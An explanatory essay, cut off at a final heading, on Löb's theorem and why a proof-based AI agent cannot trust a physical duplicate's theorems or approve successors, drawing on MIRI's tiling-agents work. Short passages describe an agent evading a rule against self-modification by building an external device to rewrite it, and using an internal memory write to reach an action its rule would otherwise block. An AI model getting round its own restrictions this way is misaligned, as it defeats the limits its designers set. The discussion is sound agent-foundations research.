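# Why a reasoning agent may trust its own theorems but not those of its physical duplicate

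## Background: theories, proofs and agents that act on proofs

An agent that acts only on what it can prove accepts a theorem once its own prover, the part that searches for proofs, has derived it. The same agent may be unable to accept that theorem from a physically identical copy of itself, even when it knows that the copy runs the same program on the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this gap in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, and called the property that such an agent lacks "naturalistic trust". Their paper came out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on "tiling" agents, which build agents like themselves that build others in turn, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

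The gap comes from a theorem in mathematical logic, published by Martin Löb in 1955, about what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs. Anyone who designs an agent to reason about reasoners of its own kind has to deal with this theorem. Patrick LaVictoire, in the expository note that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces, says the theorem is important because it captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the universe. The theorem is not in dispute. Its proof takes ten lines, and most of the later argument depends on one or another of them.

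### Peano arithmetic and coded proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference for deriving further statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A machine can therefore check whether any finite list of statements is a proof. Finding a proof is harder. A machine can generate every proof in the theory one after another, and it will eventually reach a proof of a given statement if one exists, but if none exists the search never ends.

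Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard example of a theory. It is about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke ′ that means "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "and", "if … then", "for all", "there is"). Seven basic axioms govern the arithmetical symbols. Two of them, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. The number 1 is written 0′, so 1 + 1 is 0′ + 0′. The second axiom turns this into (0′ + 0)′, and the first turns that into 0′′, which is 2.

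PA extends the seven axioms with induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a machine can still check whether a given formula is one of them.

PA has vocabulary for numbers but none for statements or proofs. Kurt Gödel got around this in 1931 by encoding statements and proofs as numbers. The method, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, assigns a number to each primitive symbol and then combines those numbers into a single code for each formula and each proof. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 5. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 5, 1, which can be turned into a single number by using its members as exponents of successive primes: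 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Factoring 2,430 gives the formula back. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be encoded in the same way. Other codings work equally well, provided that a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back.

Checking a proof is now a calculation on numbers. There is a formula Proof(p, x) that holds when p is the code of a correct proof of the statement with code x. For any particular pair of numbers, PA can prove that the formula holds or prove that it fails, whichever is true. The provability statement for A, written □A, is "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", where x is the code of A. It means that some proof of A from the axioms exists, but it doesn't identify the proof.

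Three claims about a theory T and a statement A look alike but mean different things. "T proves A" means that an actual finite list of statements, correct at every step, ends in A. "T proves □A" means that such a list ends in the statement that some number encodes a proof of A. "A is true" means that the numbers are as A describes them, whether or not A has a proof.

Someone reasoning outside T can often infer one of these claims from another. If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because the proof of A has a code number and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. If the axioms of T are true and its rules preserve truth, then everything T proves is true. But a true sentence may not be provable in T. Gödel constructed a sentence that T proves is equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself is unprovable in T. If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves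 both a statement and its negation, then Gödel's sentence is unprovable in T and therefore true.

The step from "T proves □A" to "T proves A" needs care. If T proves □A by exhibiting a particular number p that codes a proof of A, it can decode p and follow the proof to A, but if T shows only that some such p exists, it has nothing to decode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how such an existence statement can hold without any real proof. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of larger "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements greater than every ordinary number. In such a structure, an extra element may satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of A" even though no finite list of statements corresponds to it.

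An observer who believes T is sound would like T to contain the principle "if A is provable in T, then A", written □A → A, for every statement A. Together, these conditionals form the soundness schema. A person who accepts the axioms and rules of PA has every reason to accept all of these conditionals for PA, and might naturally expect PA to prove them too.

### Löb's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether sentences equivalent to their own provability are provable. (Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability.) Löb showed that they all are, which followed from a far more general result: T proves □A → A only in the trivial case where T already proves A.

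The proof needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. They hold for PA and for the usual extensions of it.

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof, T can verify its code by calculation.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B with one further step.
- Internal necessitation: T proves □A → □□A. The reasoning behind necessitation is itself simple enough for T to carry out.

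The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompleteness lists the same conditions in a different order, so it is safer to refer to them by name than by number.

Necessitation is a rule about theorems: if T proves A, then T also proves □A. It does not give T the conditional A → □A, which would mean that every truth is provable. Internal necessitation does not give T this conditional either, though both are easily confused with it.

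The proof also uses the diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that the language can express, there is a sentence B such that T proves B equivalent to the claim that B's own code has that property. The lemma gives only an equivalence that T can prove, not sameness of meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the common description of B as a sentence that talks about itself. The proof needs only the equivalence.

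Suppose, then, that T proves □A → A. Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. B ↔ (□B → A). The diagonal lemma supplies such a B.
2. □(B → (□B → A)). Necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □B → □(□B → A). Distribution, applied to line 2.
4. □B → (□□B → □A). Distribution again, applied inside line 3.
5. □B → □□B. Internal necessitation.
6. □B → □A. Lines 4 and 5, by ordinary logic.
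7. □B → A. Line 6, with the supposition □A → A.
8. B. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
9. □B. Necessitation, applied to line 8.
10. A. Lines 7 and 9.

So T proves A. Only line 7 uses the supposition; lines 1 to 6 can be derived for any statement, including a false one. The sentence B resembles the old puzzle sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", but refers to provability instead of truth. The puzzle yields a paradox because ordinary speakers accept that true sentences are true, whereas T avoids paradox because it does not, in general, prove that provable sentences are true.

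By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of the soundness schema, "if A is provable, then A", only when it also proves A. For example, T proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2" because it proves 1 + 1 = 2, and a conditional with a provable conclusion is itself provable. Such instances don't help anyone infer A from □A, since T already proves A by another route.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, follows quickly from Löb's theorem. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then the consistency of T is the statement ¬□⊥, "no proof of a contradiction exists". In classical logic this is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the instance of the soundness schema for ⊥. If T proves it, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent. Gödel's result came more than twenty years before Löb's, and this shorter derivation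 was found later.

The second theorem also yields a standard example of a theory that proves □A without proving A. The theory is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. The enlarged theory proves that a contradiction follows from PA, and so also that one follows from itself. It therefore proves □⊥ but not ⊥. A reasoner that used these axioms and inferred A whenever it had proved □A would conclude that 0 = 1.

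None of this is a reason to doubt PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the second theorem concerns derivability within one formal system and leaves open whether a conclusive argument for consistency exists outside it. Such an argument exists for many theories, and mathematicians routinely prove PA consistent in set theory. The theorem restricts only what T can prove about its own consistency.

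Changing the definition of "provable" doesn't help much either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant on which a statement counts as provable when it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. If T is consistent, Rosser's definition picks out exactly the same statements as the ordinary one, and T can prove its own "consistency" as stated in Rosser's terms. This is possible because the definition does not satisfy the derivability conditions that the proof above relies on. But an agent that used it could no longer count on combining provable statements and following their consequences in the usual way.

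### An agent that acts on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned the theorem into a problem about action by describing an agent that has a theory T, a prover that searches for proofs in T, a set of possible actions, and a goal. The agent also has a default outcome, the harmless state that results when it does nothing. It performs an action b only after it has proved Safe(b) in T, where Safe(b) is the statement "if b happens, then the goal comes about or the default outcome remains".

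The rule sets a condition on acting but does not require the agent to act. An agent without a proof does nothing, which is acceptable by the definition of the default outcome. The agent also does not rank the actions that meet the condition, or weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss.

Suppose the agent can write to two registers, places in memory that each hold a number. It earns $20 if it writes two numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and pays a $1,000 penalty if it writes a wrong pair. The $20 outcome is the goal and the $0 outcome is the default. The rule is meant to prevent the penalty.

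The right pair is 2 and 6. The agent proves in T that 2 + 6 = 8 and that 2 × 6 = 12. If T also contains the facts about the agent's surroundings (that writing a number to a register puts it there, and that the payment depends on the registers' contents), the agent can prove that writing 2 and 6 leads to the goal, and so it may write them. It has no such proof for 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but have a product of 15. One might want a proof here rather than a good guess because an agent that guesses correctly with probability p expects to gain 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p exceeds about 98 per cent.

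T has to include more than PA in this example, since PA contains nothing about registers or money. Löb's theorem still applies after we add true facts about the world to the axioms, because it holds for any theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose provability statement meets the derivability conditions.

Real systems do not work like this, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer the model as a clear-cut test case, not a design. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) start from the same kind of agent in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. They concede that the assumption is unrealistic but defend it as a starting point. Formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code, and they think a self-improving system would probably use some form of it wherever it needed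 very high confidence about the code of its future versions. They also expect many features of the analysis to have counterparts in frameworks that do not use proofs. They support this with one example, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to try to avoid the difficulty, but that turned out to have a paradox of its own.

The argument from source code is the stronger of the two, because formal proofs handle programs well. The expectation about other frameworks is a forecast, and later work has given some reason to doubt it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat the proof-based agents as the historical starting point of work on tiling and turn to agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he did not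 show that such agents tile. The proof-based model has the advantage of precision, because when an inference fails in it, one can point to the line where it fails and prove that no rearrangement would make it work.

### Building a successor

Suppose one of the agent's possible actions is to build a successor, another agent that will act later. The successor follows the same strict rule and uses the same theory T, but it may be faster or have a better method of searching for proofs. The first agent, the parent, may build it only after proving in T that doing so leads to the goal or to the default outcome.

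The parent could try to work out in advance exactly what the successor will do. In the register example it might prove that the successor will write 2 and 6, and prove separately that 2 and 6 are right. But then it could have filled the registers itself, and the successor adds nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore ask that the parent approve a successor without predicting its particular actions, a requirement they call the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The parent has to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once, from the way the successor chooses among them. In outline the reasoning runs like this, with b standing for any action open to the successor:

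1. If the successor performs b, then □Safe(b). The parent proves this by examining the successor's program, which triggers an action only when the prover has delivered a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. So if the successor performs b, then Safe(b).
4. So if the successor performs b, the goal comes about or the default outcome remains. This is what Safe(b) amounts to once b has happened.
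5. If the successor performs no action at all, the default outcome remains.
6. So building the successor leads to the goal or to the default outcome.

The parent can justify every step except line 2. Line 1 is a fact about a program, which a proof can establish, and lines 3 to 6 use ordinary logic and a fact about idleness. Line 2 is the soundness schema for the successor's theory, restricted to statements about safety. The parent and successor both use the theory T, so the parent would have to prove in T that T is sound about safety. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" only for those actions b that T already proves safe.

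That is not enough, even though a successor with a sound theory will perform only safe actions, because the parent needs line 2 for every action, including the ones it is trying to rule out. A short example, which is not from the 2013 paper, shows why this is a problem. Let C be the statement "3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12", and suppose that the successor writes 3 and 5 in the registers only after finding a proof of C in T. The parent wants to prove □C → C, that is, that a proof of C would make C true. T refutes C, because 3 × 5 is 15, so □C → C is equivalent to ¬□C, which says that no proof of C exists. T can also verify that it would prove C if it were inconsistent (□⊥ → □C), because a contradiction implies everything. From ¬□C, therefore, T could conclude ¬□⊥, its own consistency. So to promise that the successor will not write 3 and 5, the parent would have to prove that T is consistent, which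 Gödel's second theorem forbids.

In this toy case, the parent could avoid the problem by building a successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them. It could prove in T that this check works without assuming that anyone's proofs are sound, because simple arithmetic shows whether a pair is right. Most goals can't be checked so easily. For example, there may be no quick way to test whether a rewritten program will behave well on every input it may ever receive, in which case the successor's proof is its only ground for acting.

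An agent cannot prove that another agent's reasoning is sound if both use the same theory, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle. The parent therefore turns down a successor that shares its axioms, rules and standard of caution, and falls back on whatever it can prove safe directly, or on the default outcome. An agent that considers rewriting its own program is in the same position, since the rewritten agent is also a successor. The parent can approve a successor with a weaker theory that T can prove sound, but that successor can prove less than its parent, and its own successors will be able to prove less still.

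## Setting the test: the agent's own theorem and its duplicate's

A parent that builds a successor has to vouch in advance for every theorem the successor might act on. When a duplicate announces a single theorem it has already proved, the agent only has to decide whether to use it. Löb's theorem is an obstacle even in this case, where much less is at stake. Yudkowsky had noticed the difficulty five years before his paper with Herreshoff. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which he posted in August 2008, mentions in a parenthesis that self-modifying AIs may be unable to trust a proof system isomorphic to themselves, meaning one with the same structure.

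### Four kinds of trust

Section 3 of the 2013 paper names four properties that one would expect a rational agent to have but that Löb's theorem puts in doubt.

- Indefinitely tiling trust: the agent can approve a successor, which can approve a successor of its own, and so on without end, while the agents' power to prove things never falls below a fixed level.
- Reflectively coherent quantified belief: if the agent has proved that it can prove A(n) for every number n, it can also prove the single statement "for every n, A(n)".
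- Naturalistic trust: if a system in the environment is identical to one of the agent's own subroutines (such as its prover), an output of that system licenses the same actions as the subroutine's own output.
- Reflective trust: if the agent has proved that its own prover could derive A, it can use A without running the derivation.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives an example that separates reflective from naturalistic trust. An agent might have a short proof that some procedure would produce an astronomically long formal proof of A. The agent then knows that it could prove A but can't act on A until it has produced that formal proof. The example involves only one reasoner, whereas naturalistic trust always concerns a system outside the agent.

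Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their constructions achieve indefinitely tiling trust and reflectively coherent quantified belief, but they do not claim the other two properties. Their claim about quantified belief needs qualifying, because Weaver shows that no consistent theory that includes PA and has mechanically checkable axioms can have this property in the plain form given above. Let T be such a theory, and let A(n) be the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves the single statement that, for every n, T proves A(n). The reason is that either n is not such a code, and a calculation confirms this, or n is such a code, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then prove that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. The 2013 constructions can therefore achieve at most a weaker form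 of the property.

Indefinitely tiling trust and naturalistic trust are easy to confuse because both concern another reasoner of the agent's own kind. Weaver distinguishes them by what the agent must affirm. An agent that hands over the power to act must affirm every judgement the other agent might make, while an agent that reads a theorem from a display must accept only one judgement, which the other system has already made. He points out that forbidding the second agent to act turns the harder problem into the easier one, since the second agent then becomes an assistant that only proves theorems.

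Yudkowsky and Herreshoff warn against assuming that an agent that solves the harder problem has also solved the easier one. In one of their constructions, the successive agents' theories have the same axioms, symbol for symbol, and they remark that this does not obviously give the agents naturalistic trust. A parent may be able to approve a successor because of a special provision in its axioms or in its rule for acting, yet still be unable to adopt a theorem that the successor has proved.

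### The display case

*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post from December 2013, gives a simple case that can be used to test any design. An AI that reasons in PA finds an automated theorem prover in its surroundings and carefully establishes that the prover also uses PA. The prover flashes a statement on its display only when it has just completed a formal proof of it. It now flashes a lemma A that would be useful to the AI. Can the AI use the lemma?

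The case is stricter if the device is an exact duplicate of the agent, because no difference between them could then justify treating them differently. Suppose A is the statement that a rewritten program gives the same output as the old one on every input, and X is the action of replacing the old program with the rewritten one. The agent may assume the following.

- The device is physically identical to the agent and runs the same program on the same theory T.
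- The device displays a statement only after its prover has found a proof of that statement in T.
- The device is displaying A.
- If A holds, then X is safe. The agent has proved this conditional, A → Safe(X), for itself.

The display shows the lemma but not its proof, and the agent has no proof of its own. The hardware works without error, an assumption that matters only when probabilities are involved. T is sound, but the agent cannot use this as a premise.

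The table compares the agent's reasoning from its own proof of A with its reasoning from the display. The line-by-line layout is a reconstruction, but the steps on the right follow the argument in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*.

| Step | The agent's own prover derives A | The duplicate displays A |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The prover delivers a proof of A | The device shows A |
| What T proves as a result | A | □A |
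| What T proves about the action | A → Safe(X) | A → Safe(X), and by necessitation □(A → Safe(X)) |
| What follows | Safe(X) | □Safe(X), by distribution |
| Under the rule for acting | The agent may do X | The agent may not do X |

The reasoning on the right contains no mistake, but it stops one step short. The agent knows that a proof of Safe(X) exists, but its rule requires Safe(X) itself, which it could derive only from "if A is provable, then A" or the matching conditional for Safe(X).

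An observer who believes that T is sound can take that step. The observer can also predict that the agent will accept A, since a prover that works through all possible proofs will eventually reach the one its duplicate found. In Weaver's version of the case, the agent has built the other prover as an assistant and knows that it reasons correctly. Even so, the assistant can convince the agent of A only by giving the proof line by line. The agent knows that the proof would pass a check, but it still has to check the proof before accepting A.

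### Two ways to supply the missing step

One could try to give the agent the conditional □A → A for the displayed lemma alone, or for every statement at once.

For the displayed lemma alone, T already proves the conditional, because it proves A. But the agent still has to find a proof of the conditional. Löb's argument converts any such proof into a proof of A by adding ten short steps and writing out the calculations that check the coded proofs, which takes some computing but no searching. So the conditional cannot have a drastically shorter proof than A has, and an agent that looks for a proof of the conditional does essentially the work that the display was supposed to save it.

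The other option is to build the whole soundness schema into the axioms. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* calls the resulting theory PA*. It consists of PA together with the axiom "if PA* proves A, then A" for every statement A. The diagonal lemma makes this self-referential definition legitimate. An agent that reasoned in PA* would have no trouble with the display, since it could go from □A to A in one step.

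One of the axioms of PA* is "if PA* proves 3 × 5 = 56, then 3 × 5 = 56". By Löb's theorem, PA* therefore proves 3 × 5 = 56. PA* also refutes this statement, because it includes PA. It is therefore inconsistent and proves everything. An agent using PA* would prove Safe(b) for every action b, including writing 3 and 5 into the registers, which incurs the $1,000 penalty.

Using a stronger theory than PA does not help. One commenter under the post suggested that the trouble might lie in PA, which logicians study because it is easy to reason about, and that a serious AI would use a system with "more oomph". Others replied that the argument applies equally to any stronger system that can still do what PA does. An added rule may let the agent trust proofs in PA, but the enlarged system can then prove that some new statements are provable in itself without being able to prove the statements themselves.

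A later forum post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, proposes keeping the theory unchanged and placing the trust outside it. According to the post, any agent that reasons in a logic L must already believe that L is sound, since otherwise it would have no reason to expect its conclusions to hold in the world. This belief is not part of L, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Because the belief concerns proofs in L from any source, it extends to other agents' proofs.

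A commenter on that post objected that the belief has to enter the agent's reasoning somehow. Adding the axiom "L is sound" to L gives a larger logic L′, which is sound if L is. The agent now uses L′, so it can trust a reasoner that uses only L, but not one that uses L′ as it does. Adding "L together with this very belief is sound" would let it trust reasoners like itself, but leads back to inconsistency. The post's author answered that the other reasoner's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces only valid proofs in L.

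This answer is correct for a simple prover that works in L and has no beliefs about soundness. But if the agent reasons in L′, so does its exact duplicate, which may have used "L is sound" in its proof of A. The author also says that the belief leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged. If so, the agent still proves only □Safe(X), and the post does not give a new rule that would let it act on that.

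### Believing the theorem and acting on it

The agent could pass the test at the level of belief or of action. It passes at the belief level if it asserts the duplicate's theorem, so that A becomes a theorem for it as well. It passes at the action level if it acts as if it had proved A, whether or not it can assert A. In the display case, the agent passes at the belief level if it proves A based on the display, and at the action level if it does X.

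For the agent described so far, the two levels coincide, because its rule lets it act only on a proof of Safe(X). But the theory T and the rule for acting are separate parts of the design. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about its own proofs, but it does not limit what a designer may let the agent do once T has proved something. In principle, a designer could leave T as it is and relax the rule. Weaver takes this approach. He describes his agent as a machine licensed to perform an action once it has verified a certain sentence, and asks which other sentences should carry the same licence.

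The definition of naturalistic trust refers to actions, so a design that passes at the action level satisfies it. Such an agent may look incoherent, since it performs X even though its own theory does not prove Safe(X). Whether this is a defect depends on why one wanted proofs. If the aim was to prevent harmful actions, it is enough that X is safe whenever the rule permits it. Passing at the action level is not enough if the agent was meant to understand why its own conduct is safe.

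The PA* agent does X in the display case too, so doing X there is not enough evidence of a good design. Doing X counts as an agent's pass only if that agent would still refuse an action that T does not prove safe.

### Reasons to want the property

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defend the requirement, which they call the naturalistic principle, in section 5.3 of their paper. Under this principle, an agent should treat itself as part of the world, made of the same material as the rest, and should reason about its own insides by the same rules it applies to everything else.

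*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Alexei, who observes a video game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. For him, the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He is always outside the game, and nothing in it can alter his thinking. The line between internal and external is therefore clear for him, and a rule that depended on it would always give a definite answer. An agent that runs on a computer in the same room as the things it works on has no comparable line.

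Suppose the agent buys a new processor. Before installation, the processor is part of the environment, and if someone runs a prover on it, the agent can conclude only that the displayed theorems are provable. After installation, the processor performs the same calculations as part of the agent, and the agent accepts its theorems outright, even though installation changed the wiring without making the proofs any more reliable.

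The boundary of the agent is arbitrary even when nothing moves. A second processor may be on the same circuit board, at the other end of a cable, or in another building. One can choose where the agent ends, but the choice does not reflect any difference in how well the parts on either side reason. If two subroutines are physically identical and the agent knows it, the location of one outside the chosen boundary is no reason to think its theorem less likely to be true.

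The line can also be dangerous, because an external device may be able to rewrite the agent. Examples include a robot arm with access to the agent's memory, or a program on another machine with permission to install updates. If the rules forbid the agent from making a certain change directly, it may be able to build a device that makes the change from outside. The agent would then undergo the change without breaking the rule against internal changes.

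### A rule with a boundary

These objections matter more because a boundary has an advantage. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that an agent that distinguishes internal from external actions can easily avoid the Löbian obstacle. R(b) stands for "action b satisfies the rule". The agent performs b only after proving R(b) in T, and R(b) has one meaning for internal actions and another for external ones.

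- If b is external, R(b) means that b leads to the goal or leaves the default outcome in place. This is the old condition, Safe(b).
- If b is internal, R(b) means that after b the agent will perform an action c only if R(c) is provable in T.

Suppose the agent considers replacing its program with a faster one, which is an internal action. The internal half of the split rule requires the agent only to read the new program and prove that it will not trigger an action c without first finding a proof of R(c) in T. The original rule also required the agent to infer "the action is safe" from "the successor has proved its action safe", which it could not do. An observer who believes T is sound can see that every external action in the sequence will be safe, although no agent in the sequence ever proves it.

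The boundary is needed so that no external action can qualify merely because T proves that it qualifies. Consider a rule without it, on which an action b qualifies if b is safe or if T proves that b qualifies. This definition makes "if T proves that b qualifies, then b qualifies" a theorem of T for every b. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that b qualifies, whatever b is, so the agent may do anything. The split rule avoids this because its external half refers only to safety.

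The rule has a peculiar consequence in the display case, where the agent can alter its own memory to reach an action that it could not justify by reasoning from the display. (The application to this case is an addition to the argument in the 2013 paper.) Replacing the old program in the example could be internal or external, so X here is a plainly external action, such as shipping the new program to a customer. The agent can't do X directly, because it has a proof in T of □Safe(X) and the rule requires a proof of Safe(X). But it can copy A from the display into its own store of proved lemmas, which is an internal action, if it proves that it will afterwards perform only actions that T proves to satisfy the rule. T proves □A, and anything that follows from A and the axioms of T is then provable in T as well. The condition is met, so the agent copies A, derives Safe(X) from it, and does X.

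So the split rule can pass the display test at the action level, but only if someone has classified both the store of lemmas and the act of writing to it as internal. The rule's drawbacks come from that classification. The agent may turn itself into a successor that uses T, but building the same successor on a neighbouring machine is an external action, so the agent must prove the outcome safe and faces the full Löbian obstacle again. The designer also has to decide when each new processor and cable passes between external and internal.

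External devices that can rewrite the agent are a problem for the rule under either reading of its external half. If the agent must consider everything that follows from building such a device, including what its rewritten self will do, it needs to know that the rewritten self's proofs are sound, which it cannot prove. If the external half covers only direct effects on the surroundings, the agent can use the device to get around the internal half. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the rule as a way out of the obstacle, but one that the naturalistic principle excludes.

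### A theorem on the agent's own disk

The agent's store of lemmas makes it hard to separate the agent's own reasoning from everyone else's. A commenter under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* described an AI that runs on a laptop, finds a proof of a statement A, and writes "a proof of A exists" to a database on the hard drive. The owner then reboots the laptop and restarts the program, which reads the entry. It is unclear whether the entry counts as a result of the program's own reasoning, since the same program wrote it, but in a different run.

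If the restarted program treats the entry as evidence, it is in the same position as the agent in front of the display. It can examine its own code, establish that the code makes such an entry only after finding a proof, and conclude □A, but it cannot conclude A. A designer can avoid this by having the program load A itself into its list of proved lemmas at start-up. The program then accepts A and continues as if uninterrupted. The disk's contents and history are the same in both cases, so whether the program accepts A depends on how the designer has it read the disk.

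A prover deriving the fortieth line of a proof usually relies on earlier lines, which it reads from memory without deriving them again or proving that the memory is accurate. An agent that accepted nothing from physical storage could not finish any proof of useful length. Every working prover therefore accepts some stored results without checking them, and under the naturalistic principle it needs a reason to treat results stored outside its own casing differently.

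The commenter extended the example to several people who run AIs with identical source code on different laptops, and asked whether one AI that queries another is consulting its own reasoning. In another variant, an AI has kept no record of its proof. It accepts A on Saturday because it knew A on Friday, and it knew A on Friday only because it knew A on Thursday. If there was no proof at the start, this repetition gives the AI no reason to accept A. Being identical to an earlier reasoner is therefore not enough to justify accepting its theorem, even when that reasoner is oneself.

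Another comment raised the possibility of false memories. Someone could build an AI with the agent's exact source code and put "2 + 2 = 5 is true" in its memory. The AI would have no easy way to tell this entry from one that its own prover had made. Remembering the reasoning behind the entry would not be enough, because someone could have planted that too, and checking it against the source code would take as much work as redoing the calculation. The agent can make the same check on a duplicate's memory. False memories therefore give the agent no reason to prefer its own store to the display, unless it has better evidence about how its own entries got there.

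In the display case, therefore, "physically identical" must cover the contents of the duplicate's memory as well as its circuits and code, or the agent must at least have verified that the lemmas stored there came from proofs. Otherwise the agent cannot infer even □A from the display. A summary of Yudkowsky's *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, from 19 August 2008, makes the relevant point that one should trust thoughts because trustworthy rules generated them, not because one thinks them.

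### Is the refusal simply caution?

A different commenter under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* argued that nothing needed fixing. People and machines make mistakes, so a reasoner should treat results from elsewhere as less than certain. On this view, the agent's reluctance to use a theorem it has not checked makes its work harder but is not a defect in its reasoning.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) defends restraint more formally, drawing on Raymond Smullyan's idea of a "modest" agent. Such an agent is confident in particular beliefs when it has good reasons for them, such as proofs, but has no general confidence that its beliefs are accurate. The paper treats this lack of general confidence as proper epistemic caution, and constructs a logic of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem is not derivable. The logic is meant for agents that, like people, deal with reality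 using imperfect information.

Caution of this kind is reasonable, but it does not explain why the agent refuses to accept A from the display. The agent has verified the device, and by assumption the hardware makes no errors, so the refusal does not come from doubt about the device's reliability. A cautious person relies more on a colleague as the colleague's record improves, whereas the proof-based agent concludes only □A however good the device's record is. Yet it accepts A from its own prover without checking that prover's record.

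The commenter conceded the point about equal treatment, writing that if a reasoner is to give its own conclusions the same credence as those of an equally good reasoner, it should doubt its own as it doubts the other's. That would satisfy the naturalistic principle, which requires treating like systems alike but doesn't require certainty about either. The agent in the display case fails to satisfy it because it treats the two differently. Modesty in Smullyan's sense doesn't remove this difference, since a modest agent may still accept a theorem when it has the proof but decline the same theorem when it knows only that a proof exists.

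A reply in the same thread defended the project by arguing that only an agent that can get round Löb's theorem can build a reasoner more powerful than itself and give it the agent's own task, because otherwise the agent can't prove that the new reasoner will keep the agent's goals and beliefs. This is too strong as a general claim, since an agent can sometimes check a successor's work directly, as with the pair of numbers in the registers. But the reply does identify the practical drawback of refusing to trust another reasoner's theorems. An agent that has to repeat every proof gains nothing from a faster prover, whether it built, bought or found it.

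As a shortcut, the objector suggested designing a reasoner to accept the output of certain other reasoners as valid from the start. This works with one trusted prover, and a designer does the same when connecting a processor to the store of lemmas. But an exact duplicate would have the same instruction and accept the agent's output in turn. Each could then go on displaying A because the other does, with no proof anywhere, much as in the post's parable of a theorem that every thesis advisor has only heard from the one before. Unless the agent also knew how the exchange began, it could no longer justifiably conclude from the display even that a proof of A exists.

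## When the agent can see, repeat or bound the duplicate's proof

The agent in the display case loses only a shortcut, because it could eventually find a proof of A by its own search, and no theorem of logic prevents this. The loss can still be serious, because the search may take longer than the agent will exist.

A different failure occurs when the agent tries to prove in advance that whatever the duplicate displays is true. Let D(A) stand for "the duplicate displays A at some time". The agent wants T to prove D(A) → A for every statement A. Suppose the duplicate runs forever and displays every theorem it finds. T can prove □A → D(A) from the duplicate's program. If T also proved D(A) → A, it would prove □A → A and so, by Löb's theorem, A itself, whatever A is. (The derivation is not in the 2013 paper, but it needs nothing beyond Löb's theorem.) A consistent T therefore cannot prove D(A)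 → A for every A, however long the agent searches. It cannot even prove that the duplicate will never display 0 = 1, since that amounts to proving its own consistency.

### Reading the proof or repeating the search

If the duplicate shows its proof along with the theorem, the agent can check each line. The time this takes depends on the length of the proof, not on how long the duplicate took to find it. The duplicate may have tried billions of dead ends before it found a proof of 10,000 symbols, but the agent reads only the 10,000 symbols. But the duplicate must have kept the proof and have a way to send it.

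Once the agent has checked the proof, it can assert A and do X. It would do the same if the proof came from a stranger or a hostile program, so whether the device is a duplicate makes no difference. An agent that must recheck every outside proof, but not its own, still lacks naturalistic trust, though rechecking lets it manage without that trust with little effort.

The agent can repeat the duplicate's search without being shown the proof. If it knows the duplicate's starting state and all its inputs, and has a record of any random choices the duplicate made, it can run the same program and arrive at the same proof. If the duplicate worked for a thousand hours, the agent needs a thousand hours on identical hardware. The duplicate's display of the theorem only spares the agent the risk of searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

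### A bound on the length of the proof

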